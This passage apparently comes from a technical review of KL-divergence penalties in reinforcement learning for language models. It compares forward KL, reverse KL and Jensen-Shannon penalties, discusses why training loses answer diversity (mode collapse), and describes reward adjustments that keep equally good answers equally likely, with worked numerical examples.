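| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

The two KL directions nearly tied on Bird, but forward KL preserved much more of the model's existing abilities on the other tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that reverse KL is a primary cause of lost diversity.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the versions differ in more than the divergence. The forward KL and JS versions used text saved from the starting model, while the reverse KL version used the current model's own text. The amount of saved text also mattered. When the JS version used answers to all the training questions instead of only the easier ones, pass@16 rose from 72.4 to 76.6 on Bird and from 84.1 to 90.3 on Spider, though accuracy on one try at Bird fell from 62.8 to 57.4.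 An alpha-divergence with α = 0.2, which is fairly close to reverse KL, scored 57.9 on maths when it used saved answers, much nearer to forward KL's 61.0 than to reverse KL's 48.5. Rehearsing old answers may therefore explain much of the benefit.

Reverse KL doesn't always reduce pass@k. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths, its average pass@k rose from 65.4 to 68.0 with reverse KL, 70.4 with forward KL and 70.7 with JS. On AIME 2025, a harder test, all three trained models did worse than the starting model.

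Other studies of the penalty differ on which direction of KL works better. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better for maths with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept the text too random. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) penalised distance from the policy that had generated the latest training text. Forward KL made learning more stable but lowered final performance.

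*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found the opposite, that forward KL worked clearly better. Its reference was a rough modification of the current policy, designed to protect unusual tokens. The paper argues that reverse KL made the model copy this imperfect reference too closely, while forward KL mainly stopped it from dropping plausible tokens. A reference model in these methods is not an expert, so imitating it closely may not be desirable.

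### Does reverse KL have to lose diversity?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, dispute the usual explanation. They point out that reward and penalty together define a target distribution. With a reverse KL penalty of weight β, the best possible policy is

G(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β),

where y is an answer, R(y) its reward and π_ref the reference model. Training minimises the reverse KL from the policy to G. A flexible enough policy can match G, whatever the divergence, so if the trained model lacks variety, the first thing to check is whether G has any.

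Suppose the reference model answers "left" with probability 0.7 and "right" with probability 0.3. If both answers earn the same reward, the target distribution G keeps those proportions for every β, so training never favours the rarer answer. If "right" earns 0.1 more, its probability under G is 0.54 at β = 0.1 and 0.9999 at β = 0.01. Even a perfectly trained model would therefore be almost deterministic at β = 0.01.

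GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward KL penalty can also produce a concentrated target. The best policy under this penalty is βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where the constant Λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the same example at β = 0.01, it gives "right" 93% and "left" about 7%. The direction still matters, because a reverse KL penalty leaves "left" with 0.01%. The conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the more careful claim that the penalty affects both the target and the divergence that training minimises.

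GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. Across a range of penalty weights, all but one run with the standard method collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which was already more likely under the starting model. The target would keep the starting model's proportions, so unless those were extremely lopsided, the training process must have contributed to the collapse. Policy gradient methods reinforce an answer each time they sample it, which can widen an early lead.

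*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, whose effect a KL penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that equally good outcomes end up equally likely.

GX-Chen and colleagues instead adjust the rewards. They pick the good answer z that the reference model finds most likely, and give every good answer y a reward of

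R(z) + β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)).

The bonus exactly cancels the reference model's preference, so G gives all good answers the same probability. In the running example, with β = 0.1 and a reward of 1 for each side, the reward for "right" becomes 1.085 and the target gives each side a probability of 0.5. With this change, many runs of the 1-or-2 experiment produced both answers almost equally often, and the method worked with either KL direction. In a creative writing test, the method averaged 4.14 distinct answers with reverse KL and 4.62 with forward KL, compared with 3.96 for GRPO. These differences are uncertain because the standard errors are about 0.25.

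This argument seems to contradict Kruszewski and colleagues, who blame the divergence, not the target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests how both can be right. If the model can't reach the target, a weak penalty lets small gains in accuracy outweigh closeness to the base model, which favours policies that give nearly the same answer every time. Suppose the base model has 16 equally likely correct proofs. Collapsing onto one of them adds about ln 16, or 2.77, to the reverse KL from the base model. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, accuracy must rise by 28 percentage points to make up for this. At β = 0.001, a rise of 0.28 points is enough. If the model could be fully accurate while keeping all 16 proofs, dropping any would increase the KL without improving accuracy.

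Kruszewski and colleagues' own results fit this account. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.1 to GRPO raised pass@256 from 81.0 to 87.0 and lowered pass@1 from 70.0 to 60.7. Their forward KL setting scored similarly, at 88.0 and 61.8, so a stronger penalty had much the same effect as changing the divergence. The penalty in their formula is reverse KL, although GX-Chen and colleagues warn that GRPO's usual estimate of it may accidentally correspond to forward KL.
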